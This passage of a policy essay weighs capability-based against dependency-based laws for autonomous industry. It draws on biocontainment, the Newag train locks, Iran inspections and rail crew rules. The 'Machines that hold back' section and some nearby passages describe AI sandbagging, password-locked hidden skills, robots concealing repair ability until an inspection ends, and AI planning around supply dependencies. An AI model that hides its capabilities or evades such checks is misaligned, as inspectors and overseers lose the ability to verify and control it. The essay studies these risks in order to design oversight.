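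The best strains produced no detectable escapees in 14 days, which puts the escape rate below about one in 450 billion given the number of cells tested. The US National Institutes of Health accepts up to one in 100 million, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. A second team altered 22 essential proteins to need synthetic amino acids. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety*, a review, reports that strains with one such protein escaped at rates below about one in a million, and that combining several lowered the rate further. The team's best strain, with three altered proteins, had no detectable escapees after 20 days.

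The dependency also works in *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* reports an escape rate below one in 2.7 billion over 15 days.

#### How the bacteria escaped

Mandell and colleagues' earlier strains did produce escapees, and the team sequenced some to find out why. Seven, from strains that shared one altered enzyme, had mutations that disrupted Lon, a protein that destroys badly folded proteins. Without Lon, the cells could survive with defective enzymes built from natural amino acids. The machinery that inserts bipA had been inserting some natural amino acids by mistake, so the team blocked this kind of escape by limiting that machinery. In other escapees, a mutation had probably made an altered enzyme more stable.

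Bacteria can also acquire genes from one another. Mandell and colleagues mixed their strains with ordinary *E. coli* and found that escape became rarer as they altered more enzymes, because the incoming DNA had to replace a larger part of the genome.

Adding a second dependency didn't always reduce escape. *E. coli* that needed a natural ingredient of its cell wall escaped at a rate of about one in 110 million, and the rate barely changed when the team made it need thymine too. Two enzymes altered to need the synthetic amino acid bipA prevented escape better together than alone, particularly if a natural amino acid that could replace bipA in one enzyme did not work in the other.

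The strain that needed the cell-wall ingredient also shows why a low mutation rate is not enough. It met the official standard, but when the team put it in a broth containing dead bacteria, it got the ingredient from the remains and multiplied, while the strains that needed bipA did not multiply.

Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues, in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, tested one of the bipA strains for longer, gradually reducing its supply of bipA over 100 days. This favored cells that needed less of it. They observed no escape, but the evolved bacteria grew normally on a tenth of the bipA their ancestors needed. These bacteria had acquired mutations in genes that help move molecules across the cell's outer layers, and may have been pumping less bipA out.

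### What carries over to machines

The measured escape rates are weak evidence of how well a similar dependency would hold for machines. Bacteria escape through random mutations, so a rate of one in 450 billion measures the odds of escape by blind trial and error. An AI system that needed bipA would face very different odds because it could plan. It could look up how to make the compound, or order some under a false name. The bacteria that escaped from the stronger designs were also so sickly that ordinary *E. coli* quickly outgrew them, whereas an AI system that found a way around the dependency could send the method to every other site.

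The design principles carry over better. One is to build the need into a working part instead of adding a switch. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a strain that produces the antidote to a toxin only when it has a synthetic amino acid. About one escapee arose per 71,000 cell divisions. Mandell and colleagues counted cells instead of divisions, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is very large. An industrial pump that checks a filter's electronic tag before running has a similar switch. A robot could bypass that check, but it would have nothing to bypass in a pump whose bearings seize without a particular lubricant.

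Requiring two dependencies adds little over requiring one if the same workaround defeats both. For example, a law might require a site to buy its gears and pump housings from outside, but one good machine tool could make both.

The 100-day experiment also suggests that a regulator who counts the parts in a warehouse could misjudge how long they will last. If the example data centre cut its use of parts as sharply as the bacteria cut their use of bipA, its 90-day reserve would last 900 days, even though the number of parts in the warehouse would be the same.

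Legislators would also want a way to restart a factory after cutting off its supplies, which the biologists didn't need for their bacteria. Kunjapur and colleagues grew their bacteria alongside human cells and found that restoring bipA after two days without it did not revive them. That is ideal for an escaped microbe, but officials would hesitate to cut off a factory's supplies if doing so ruined it, for instance because molten metal had set inside the furnaces.

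### Repair locks on tractors and trains

Some manufacturers already use software to control who may repair their machines. *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, says that the tractor maker John Deere blocked independent repairs for years and threatened workshops with legal action. The company relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that restricts breaking digital copy protection. A farmer with the tools, the parts and a good mechanic might still depend on the manufacturer for repairs.

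In 2022, four Impuls trains belonging to a regional operator in Lower Silesia, Poland, would not start. The operator sent them to an independent workshop, SPS, rather than their manufacturer, Newag, according to Railway Technology. SPS could not get them running either. RailTarget reports that with more than half of the trains out of service, the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention one. SPS, which faced daily penalties for the delay, hired the hacker group Dragon Sector to examine the software.

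Dragon Sector concluded that someone had programmed some of the trains to lock themselves. One lock counted the days a train stood idle, and another used GPS to detect when a train was at an independent workshop. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* adds that trains failed to start after travelling a million kilometres, and that several would no longer start after 21 November 2022, for no apparent reason. The hackers got the affected trains running again.

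Newag denies programming its trains to fail. In its white paper *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company says it had no motive, because maintenance brings in only about 5% of its business and its reputation depends on reliable trains. Poland's national computer emergency response team nonetheless considered the hackers' findings trustworthy. The competition authority opened an inquiry, and prosecutors took up the case.

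Spider's Web reports that Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw for more than 6.4 million złoty, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk for more than 5.1 million over damage to its reputation and other complaints. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' downtime. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Newag installed the locks.

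#### Who holds the parts and keys

If Dragon Sector is right, the operator owned the trains and had mechanics willing to repair them, but the manufacturer could still keep them from running. A repair dependency gives power to whoever controls the parts, tools or unlocking codes, often a company.

If the example data centre's 200 robots accepted only parts that their manufacturer had digitally signed, the manufacturer could gradually stop the site by refusing to sign any more. The site's own mechanics could not keep it running. Public officials could stop it this way only if they could give the manufacturer orders, which would be difficult if the manufacturer were abroad. The manufacturer would also lose a customer by refusing. And if the manufacturer had automated its own factory and sales office, the data centre might depend on another company without depending on any person.

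Such a lock can also be fragile. Anyone who could get past the trains' software could do the work of Newag's mechanics, and a small group of outsiders got past it. An AI system with similar skills could presumably do the same for its own robots.

Newag's lawsuits show that people who examine a manufacturer's software locks risk years in court, even if the law is on their side. The EU's highest court has confirmed that copyright law permits reverse engineering in some situations, but a law on autonomous industry would do better to give inspectors an explicit right to read a machine's software. Otherwise a regulator might conclude that a site physically depends on repairs when it only needs an unlock code.

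### Unwritten expertise in chip factories

Some inputs, such as the unwritten know-how in chip factories that Cotra and Lee disagree about, are harder to copy than a part or a code. Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan handle specific problems, such as which settings one machine needs. He suspects that the factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and still need people because machines sometimes break, often at night. Advanced chips may be hard to make in the United States mainly because this knowledge is hard to pass on.

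AI Impacts uses a similar argument to suggest that an AI with long-term goals would not suddenly kill everyone, because its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people could notice an AI making chips much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its aims.

Cotra replies that AI systems will learn this work because companies profit from teaching them, which weakens both arguments. She says demand from AI companies is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their most advanced chips, and she expects strong pressure to build more factories. Lee doubts that removing the workers would make a factory run much faster, but he agrees that companies will try to automate the tasks that hold back production. If they do, AI systems will practise making chips openly, as part of ordinary business, and nobody will have much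 reason to treat it as a warning sign.

Cotra also suggests that AI systems could relearn the work by trial and error, but they would have to do so before their existing chips wore out. If chips last six years, an AI population that could manage on half its hardware would have about three years to restart production. Lee thinks people might need decades, and AI systems that took that long would run out of chips. But Cotra expects these systems to be much better than today's at learning unfamiliar tasks, and neither she nor Lee has any direct measurements to support their estimates.

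Legislators would find it hard to preserve this dependency on technicians. They would have to stop companies from recording how technicians work or training AI on the recordings, although factories have good reasons to write down what their best people know. The loss would also be nearly permanent, because once copies of a model that has learned a technician's job have spread, no regulator can be sure of deleting them all. A stockpile of parts, by contrast, can run out. Many of the technicians also live in Taiwan, where another country's law could not protect their right to refuse.

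### Writing a supply requirement into law

A law that relied on parts or materials would need at least three provisions that a licensing law can do without. It would have to limit stocks, name the suppliers and stop the site from making the part itself. With placeholder numbers, it might say:

> (1) The operator may hold no more than 14 days' supply of the listed part, including parts in spare machines and parts recoverable from broken ones. (2) Only suppliers named in the site's operating licence may deliver the part. A person must approve each delivery, and may refuse without losing pay or employment. (3) The operator may not have access to any machine that can make the part or a substitute.

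The stock limit is hard to define because a day's supply depends on how hard the site is running. If the use of parts falls in proportion to activity, a site that switches off four-fifths of its servers can make 14 days' supply last 70 days. An inspector would have to calculate the limit from the lowest level of operation that the public would still consider dangerous.

Small stocks also cause accidental stops. Suppose deliveries are interrupted about once a year, for random lengths of time that average five days. If the site has a full 14-day stock each time, about 6% of interruptions will outlast it, so the site will run out about once every 16 years. With a 90-day stock it would almost never run out, but people who wanted to stop the site by cutting off deliveries would have to wait three months.

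If the law named the suppliers, an operator could not quietly replace one that refused to deliver. But if the only named supplier were the robots' manufacturer, the law would give that company the sort of power that Newag allegedly had over the trains. Alternatively, a public depot could hold the parts and release a week's supply at a time. Officials could then stop deliveries themselves, and a hacker who defeated the site's software would still have no parts. The depot would need guards, since the site's robots might be able to break in.

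The ban on making the part is a capability limit, and it is hard to enforce if the part is simple. A workshop with a few general-purpose machine tools could probably make filters, seals and brackets. It could not make an advanced chip, but chips last for years, so withholding them would stop a site far too slowly for an emergency. The parts that a site uses up quickly tend to be easy to make.

BipA was unusual because the bacteria needed a constant supply and could not find it anywhere else. The closest industrial equivalents may be specialised chemicals that spoil. Chip factories print circuits using photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that few companies can make to the required purity. It keeps for only months, which limits how much a factory can usefully store. A data centre has no obvious equivalent, so its designers would have to create one, perhaps a coolant that breaks down within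 weeks, and make sure the servers could not be cooled with water instead.

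## What an inspector would have to prove

An inspector enforcing a supply requirement would have to establish that the site has no hidden stock, no second supplier and no machine that could make the part, because a site depends on an input only if nothing else can provide it. A capability-based rule also requires proof of a negative, since the inspector must be satisfied before clearing a robot that it cannot do the restricted work, even if nobody has ever seen it do that work.

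Under both rules, it is easier to prove a violation than to prove compliance. An inspector who sees a robot repair another robot knows that it can do so, but a failed repair may only mean that the robot lacked the right software that day. Similarly, a data centre that runs for a year without its mechanics does not need them, but one that stops may have done so because its operator let it stop.

### Dexterity and wireless connections

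The two readers of Understanding AI disagreed about which rule would be easier to enforce. One wanted on-site operators and said that repair robots should never take orders from the internet. This reader thought the rule would still be affordable if one person could control up to ten robots. The other wanted to ban dexterous robots, and replied that people everywhere would have strong economic reasons to break such a rule, so violations had to be easy to detect. This second reader thought it was easier to tell whether a robot has human-level dexterity than whether it has a wireless connection, but conceded that a ban would have a huge economic cost.

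A robot's hardware is much easier to inspect than its wireless connection. An inspector can count the joints in its hands and measure their grip, and a government can buy one robot to learn about the hardware of every other copy. A wireless connection, however, may exist only at certain times. A radio receiver might catch a robot transmitting during a visit, but not one that goes online for a minute after the inspector has left.

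A robot's dexterity depends on its software as well as its hands, so it can change as quickly as a connection can. For violations to be easy to see, the law would have to ban the hands themselves.

Checking for a connection would not be enough for the on-site rule either, because some robots, such as Figure's, run their AI on board and may have no human controller even when they have no connection. An inspector would learn more by asking the operator to let go of the controls and seeing whether all ten robots stop. This test takes a few minutes and needs no radio equipment, but it works only if the robots behave during the inspection as they do on other days.

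### Machines that hold back

AI systems sometimes perform below their ability on tests. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. In some experiments, language models gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score would lead their developers to restrict or retrain them. In others, researchers trained a model to hide a skill until someone typed a password. These situations were artificial, often with the motive spelled out for the model, and did not involve repair robots, but they show that a low score can understate what a system can do.

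A manufacturer could program a robot to perform below its ability during a test, so the robot would not need any aims of its own to do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. A robot maker facing a ban on robot repair would be tempted to do something similar.

Suppose an inspector gives a robot the ten repair trials in the model capability clause and it fails all ten. If the software is performing as well as it can, this is reasonable evidence that the robot's success rate is below 26%, since a robot with that rate would fail all ten only about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the inspector would need about 300 failures in a row, or roughly 100 days of continuous testing at eight hours a trial. If the software is deliberately underperforming, the robot may still be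 able to make the repairs, however many trials it fails.

Inspectors could have their own staff operate the robot by remote control, which would give its software little chance to conceal what the hardware can do. They could also train the software further on repair tasks. In experiments with language models, a little extra training has often brought out a hidden skill, though not reliably enough to prove that a model has no hidden skills. The manufacturer would have to hand over its software for this training, which it might resist more than a factory visit.

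Dependency-based rules have the same problem when a site depends on human mechanics. An inspector could send the mechanics home to see whether the site keeps running, but robots that can repair one another could hide this by waiting until the test ended. A licence with a cut-off is easier to check, because the inspector only needs to know whether anything on the site can bypass one guarded switch. The operator would also have less reason to hide the robots' skill at repairs, since the law would not penalise it.

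### Limits on Iran's enrichment

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both kinds of evidence in Iran. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a plant that makes reactor fuel is also capable of making bomb material.

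In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit that capability. The limits were meant to lengthen its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (by convention, 25 kilograms of uranium-235). According to the Arms Control Association (2021), an American non-profit, breakout time was two to three months before the negotiations, and the agreement was supposed to keep it at 12 months for more than a decade.

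*Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the agreement's technical terms. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and its enrichment could not exceed 3.67%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could check many of the terms by counting, measuring or sealing physical things.

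| What Iran accepted | For how long | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | Enter the buildings daily on request |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | Measure enrichment with instruments on the production line |
| Surplus centrifuges in storage | 15 years | Monitor them continuously, including with electronic seals |
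| An inventory of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | Count and number every one |
| All uranium ore concentrate sent to a declared conversion plant | 25 years | Monitor its production and transfer |

Iran also had to declare the machines that made rotor tubes and let the IAEA monitor them, so the controls began before a centrifuge existed. At the unfinished Arak reactor, it agreed to fill the openings of the core vessel with concrete, which an inspector can see. A comparable measure for robots would be to remove their hands rather than delete their software, which anyone could reinstall.

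Counting centrifuges did not show how much uranium they could enrich. The one-year breakout estimate used the first-generation machines' observed output, which was several times below the theoretical maximum. If Iran had increased each machine's output, its breakout time would have shrunk without any change in the number inspectors counted. The parties recognised this to some extent in Annex I, which called for an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three types of centrifuge.

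Estimates for later years also depended on unpublished plans. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington think tank, had put breakout time in the agreement's thirteenth year at six months. After the Associated Press obtained Iran's plan for new centrifuges, the institute cut its estimate to four months.

Some commitments left inspectors with nothing to count. Iran promised not to develop computer models of nuclear explosive devices, but Annex I gives no specific way to check for them. The IAEA could ask to visit a suspicious site, and a dispute over access could last up to 24 days. That delay is tolerable for uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to clean up, but an operator could erase a robot's repair program in seconds.

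### Fuel for Bushehr

Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. In February 2005 Russia agreed to supply the fuel for ten years, and Iran agreed to return it after use, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Used fuel contains plutonium, which a country can separate for weapons. The United States then dropped its opposition to the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*.

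This arrangement is a partial example of a dependency-based control. Iran needed fuel that Russia could withhold, but no rule forbade Iran to develop a substitute. Russia had also proposed to do all of Iran's enrichment, which would have come much closer to a mandated dependency, but Fox News (2015) reports that Iran resisted the idea.

An inspector can easily count the fuel assemblies that arrive at a nuclear plant, and can check whether each is in storage, in the reactor or in the pool for used fuel. The first delivery to Iran's Bushehr plant, for example, consisted of 163 assemblies for the reactor core and 17 spares, each with 312 fuel elements, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008).

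Counting fuel assemblies does not prove that the reactor needs Russia, though. An inspector also has to examine Iran's enrichment plants to find out whether Iran could make enough fuel itself. The 2015 agreement limited that capability, which helped keep the reactor physically dependent on Russia. It capped Iran's enriched uranium stockpile at 300 kilograms, not counting Russian assemblies. *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had 72 tonnes of fuel at Bushehr in 2026, more than 200 times the amount allowed under that cap.

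By June 2025, Bushehr probably still needed foreign fuel, but this was almost no indication of how close Iran was to a bomb. Iran had about six tonnes of uranium enriched to between 2% and 5%, less than a tenth of the weight of the fuel at Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that it also had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. That smaller stock would contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the amount used to define breakout. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that a power plant needed its crew even though a robot factory next door needed nobody.

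Supplying fuel for Iran's reactor also gave Russia little control over Iran's enrichment. The fuel was ready in April 2005, but Russia did not start delivering it until December 2007. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributes the wait to controversy over the project and construction delays. World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor* reported that, when deliveries began, Russia's foreign ministry said Iran would not need its own enrichment plant in the medium term. Iran continued to enrich uranium.

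The promise to return used fuel has also proved weaker than it sounded. Rosatom's head said in 2026 that 210 tonnes of used fuel were at the plant, and Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports plans to move used fuel into a new dry storage facility early in 2027. Some would be there anyway, because it has to cool for years before shipping. But the plant joined the grid in 2011, and a new storage facility suggests that much of the fuel will not leave soon.

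A lesser-known part of the 2015 agreement may be a better model for a supply requirement. Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses uranium enriched to almost 20%. If Iran could not find a commercial supplier, the other parties would deliver the material in batches of about five kilograms. They would send each batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or otherwise made it ready for the reactor. A public depot could treat robot parts the same way, releasing the next week's supply once an inspector had seen the last week's parts installed. To build up a hidden stock, the operator would have to fool the inspector every week.

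### What inspectors can still see in Iran

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement (JCPOA) in 2018, and Iran stopped observing its limits on centrifuge research in September 2019. By December 2020, breakout time was down to three or four months. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* says that Iran could easily dismantle and store its advanced centrifuges, but could not undo what it had learned from running them. It predicts that this knowledge would affect breakout time only slightly if the limits returned. The effect could be much greater for robots, because repair knowledge can be kept as a program that works as soon as someone installs it.

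In February 2021 the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, and it can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites, and the inspectors left. They returned to Bushehr and almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran later that year, according to the IAEA and IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. Iran ended the agreement on wider inspections that November, and a new war began in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had still not been allowed into the bombed sites as of 19 November 2026.

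The IAEA cannot verify the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium. It does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Satellite images have shown vehicles near a tunnel that held some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Remote monitoring has found no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, but the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that "nothing replaces access".

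Bushehr has been the exception, with inspectors visiting in June and September 2026, though EEAS complained in September that the IAEA had been unable to inspect anything in Iran during the latest reporting period. Rosatom specialists helped with repairs, and the plant reconnected to the grid with new fuel on 24 November, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid*.

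Once inspectors lose access, their count of centrifuges becomes less useful every month, but a supplier still knows what it has delivered. Russia also has its own specialists at the plant, though its records cover only Russian deliveries and would not reveal another source. The comparison doesn't show that dependencies are generally easier to inspect, because Iran has much less to hide at a power reactor than at a store of near-weapons-grade uranium, and it needs IAEA equipment at the reactor before it can move the used fuel.

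Iran's case also shows why a statute should say what happens when an inspector cannot reach a conclusion. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, before the bombing, but did not report the breach to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months later. A law on autonomous industry could avoid a similar delay by treating any site that refuses an inspection as autonomous until its operator proves otherwise.

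### Who would cheat

Under a capability-based rule, the manufacturer would have the first chance to cheat, by designing a robot to appear less capable than it is or by leaving out software that it expects buyers to add. Inspectors could concentrate on a fairly small number of manufacturers, much as the IAEA monitored the machines that made centrifuge parts. They could keep samples of each model and retest them whenever better software appeared. They would still need to pay some attention to the sites, because buyers could add the missing software themselves.

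Under a dependency-based rule, the operator is more likely to be the one who cheats. It might hide a stockpile, arrange for a contractor to step in or disable a cut-off. A test of the robot at the factory would not reveal any of this, so inspectors would have to visit each site and look into its suppliers. For comparison, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, or about ten days for each, according to Anews. At that rate, a country with 2,000 automated sites would need about 20,000 inspector-days a year, though sites that relied on a licence with a cut-off should take less time.

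### Workers as informants

Workers are on site every day, including between inspectors' occasional visits. In the discussion under his essay in Understanding AI, Lee argued that a rogue AI would find it hard to build a robot army in secret because it would have to recruit many skilled people. They would work out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government.

Workers are useful informants only if they understand enough of the operation to recognise a violation. In another reader's example, a rogue AI in control of an Amazon warehouse could send goods anywhere, and the workers who picked and packed them would not notice anything unusual.

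The example data centre's mechanics would probably notice if someone else were repairing its robots. If 1% of its 200 robots fail each day, the mechanics should see about 60 broken robots in a month. If they saw only 30, they would have good reason to ask who was repairing the rest. The operator might explain the difference by saying the robots had better bearings, and an inspector could ask to examine them.

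Mechanics also have a personal interest in reporting an operator that is replacing them illegally. Engineers at a robot manufacturer may have the opposite interest under a capability-based rule, because their pay depends on selling the robot. Some would report a hidden skill anyway, but they would be acting against their employer and probably their own careers.

The mechanics' interest changes if the robots have learned to do repairs but the operator still employs the mechanics. The site is then already in breach of a rule that requires it to need human repair. The mechanics might well keep quiet, because if they report the breach, an inspector may close the site and they may lose the jobs the rule was meant to protect. A law could reduce the risk of reporting by requiring the operator to remove the repair software, or accept a licence with a cut-off, before an inspector could consider closure.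 It could also guarantee the mechanics' pay in the meantime.

If a site needs people only to sign its licence, it may have no mechanics left to report anything. The officials who sign work elsewhere and may never see the robots. Legislators who chose this dependency because it was easy to inspect might want to keep a few independent technicians on site as witnesses, even if the site could run without them.

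Governments can also pay informants. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. A reward may bring in one source but also give a government an excuse to exclude others.

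### Inspections in another country

A rule has to work in countries that would rather not follow it. A hardware limit has an advantage when robots are traded, because any importing country can buy one and take it apart. The advantage is much smaller for robots that a country makes and keeps at home, and checking the hardware reveals little about a robot's software.

A licence is harder for foreigners to trust. An inspector from another country might confirm that the cut-off works and that only five officials can sign, but could not know whether those officials would ever refuse their own government. Each country could instead hold one of the keys to the other's sites, or supply a part that the other could not make. It would then control the input itself, as Russia controls Bushehr's fuel, but it could also use that control in an unrelated dispute.

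Every such arrangement requires the host country to let inspectors in. Inspectors would already be in Plan A's monitored zones, but only for as long as the host government allowed it. Iran now says it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

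Governments might have a similar fear about inspections of autonomous industry, and a dependency-based rule could make it worse. A capability inspection mainly puts trade secrets at risk, but a thorough dependency inspection produces a list of what each power plant and data centre needs to run and how long each could keep running without it. A hostile state could use that list to plan an attack.

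## What each approach costs innovation

Either kind of law would probably cost more through the automation it prevents than through inspections. If the example data centre has to keep its 40 staff after robots can do their jobs, the operator pays wages for work it no longer needs. If the law instead bans robots that can repair robots, manufacturers may never develop one for the mines and hospitals that could have used it. That loss is harder to estimate than wages, and easier for legislators to overlook, because it doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

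Dependency-based laws tend to raise wage costs and capability-based laws tend to keep some machines from being built, but either kind can do both, depending on how legislators write it. A capability-based ban on repair robots also keeps mechanics on the payroll, and a dependency-based law that made every site depend on human mechanics would remove most of the reason to develop a repair robot.

### Fixing a result or a method

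Legislators can write either definition as what Borson and Xu call a performance-based standard, which specifies a result, or as a prescriptive standard, which specifies a method.

| | Fixes the method | Fixes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | No robot hand may have more than ten joints | No robot may complete five of ten test repairs |
| Dependency-based | The site must employ 40 mechanics | The site must stop within 14 days if licensed people withdraw |

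Rules about methods are easy to check but often block the wrong products. A ten-joint limit might keep a strawberry-picking robot off the market even if it could not repair anything, while allowing a three-joint tool that makes repairs by swapping snap-in modules.

Rules about results leave more room for invention. An operator that only has to stop within 14 days can accept a short licence instead of employing 40 mechanics, and a manufacturer that only has to fail the repair test can still sell a dexterous robot for other work. But companies also look for the cheapest way to satisfy the test, which may be to cheat. Small robot makers would also find it harder than large ones to afford the 80 hours of repair trials needed to prove the result.

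Legislators can combine the two forms by requiring a particular method but exempting any company that gets an equally good result another way, as the United States does with train crews.

### Two people on a freight train

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires most American trains to carry at least two crew members, usually a conductor and an engineer, who drives the train. Crews had shrunk from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court's decision on the rule, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Some smaller railroads had gone down to one.

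The rule has exceptions. Smaller railroads can generally continue one-person operations that are at least two years old, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the agency and take certain precautions. The largest railroads must apply for approval and submit a risk assessment. The public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days. It approves the application if one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. A railroad could replace the conductor with better technology if it could show that safety would not suffer.

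#### A $6.6 million rule

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the rule would cost about $6.6 million over ten years, or $0.9 million a year, discounted at 7%. Two-thirds of that pays for alerters, devices that sound an alarm and then brake the train if the engineer stops responding. Most of the rest pays for paperwork. The estimate includes nothing for conductors' wages, because the agency reasoned that a railroad already using two people would not have to change anything.

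Railroads objected that the rule's largest cost was the savings they would lose by being unable to switch to one-person crews. The agency's 2016 estimate for an earlier version of the rule was as high as $27.7 million, and the railroads attributed most of the drop from that estimate to the agency's decision to ignore labour costs. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this because extra crew members had accounted for only about $2 million of the earlier figure after accounting for exceptions. The majority also thought it speculative to assume that the agency would refuse applications. Judge Branch dissented, arguing that the agency should have counted labour costs, as it had in 2016 for one-person operations that the rule might delay or prevent.

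The dispute is largely about what would happen without the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the large railroads would have removed 10,000 conductors who each cost $100,000 a year. The rule would then cost $1 billion a year, more than a thousand times the official estimate. But if union contracts would have kept the conductors anyway, the rule adds almost no cost. Vantuono reports in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that no large railroad used one-person crews at the time because of existing labour agreements. He also thinks the rule makes such crews extremely difficult, if not impossible, to introduce.

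A law on autonomous industry that required human mechanics would raise the same problem. The requirement would seem almost free at first, because nearly every site would already employ them. Its cost would grow as robots improved, so an estimate based on today's staffing would leave out most of it.

#### Whether the second person makes trains safer

The Federal Railroad Administration did not put a value on the rule's benefits because it lacked the data. It pointed instead to longer trains, research on how crews share mental work, and a rise in accidents caused by human factors, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. It also relied on public comments, including an engineer's account of a conductor who ran onto the nose of a locomotive to warn a child after the horn and bell failed.

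None of this measures how much safer a two-person crew is than a one-person crew. Judge Branch noted that the agency had not connected the rise in accidents to crew size or named any accident that a second person would have prevented. Concern about one-person crews had grown after a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew size contributed to the accident. The large railroads' trade association said that the rule had "no proven connection to rail safety" (AAR, 2024).

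The Eleventh Circuit majority replied that major rail accidents are rare and catastrophic, so an agency need not wait for enough of them to produce good statistics. That standard is reasonable for a court, which only has to decide whether the agency acted reasonably, but it doesn't settle whether the conductors are worth their wages.

A staffing rule can also leave that question unanswered. If the large railroads always use two people, nobody learns how their trains would perform with one. The crew rule partly avoids this by requiring any railroad with special approval to report its safety data every year. A law requiring human mechanics could similarly let a few sites operate without them under close supervision, so legislators could see what the requirement achieves.

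The alerter is a much cheaper way to make a train depend on a person. At low speeds, if the engineer does nothing for about two minutes, it gives warnings and then brakes the train. Like the dead man's pedal, it is a necessity requirement. All the alerters together cost about $4.4 million over ten years. A conductor can do far more, such as setting hand brakes or clearing a blocked crossing, but the train doesn't stop automatically if the conductor leaves. Legislators who only wanted machines to stop without people could therefore avoid much of the cost of employing people to do the work.

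### Automated ports

Limits on automation do less harm if the automation doesn't work very well. Ports offer some evidence relevant to the dockworkers' contract, which bans fully automated terminals. In a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in 2018, people in the industry reported that automation had cut ports' operating expenses by 15% to 35% but had reduced productivity by 7% to 15%. They had expected productivity to rise. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

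Such comparisons usually measure productivity by how quickly a port handles ships or containers. A terminal that moves the same number of containers with half the workers doubles its output per worker without becoming faster. The ban could therefore cost terminal owners a good deal in wages while making little difference to how quickly their customers are served.

Comparisons between ports also have a selection problem. Ports with expensive labour or little land have more reason to automate, and they might have performed differently even without automation. The terminals in these studies also used older automation, which handles unexpected problems poorly, such as a damaged container. Better AI might remove that weakness, so the studies are weaker evidence that a ban in the 2030s would do little harm than that people expected too much of port automation in the 2010s.

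### Forty jobs

The example data centre's 40 staff cost $6 million a year, assuming $150,000 each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, so a 100-megawatt site would cost at least $5 billion. Spread over six years, roughly as long as the chips last, that is about $830 million a year. Keeping all 40 people, even with no work for them to do, would add about 0.7% to that annual cost.

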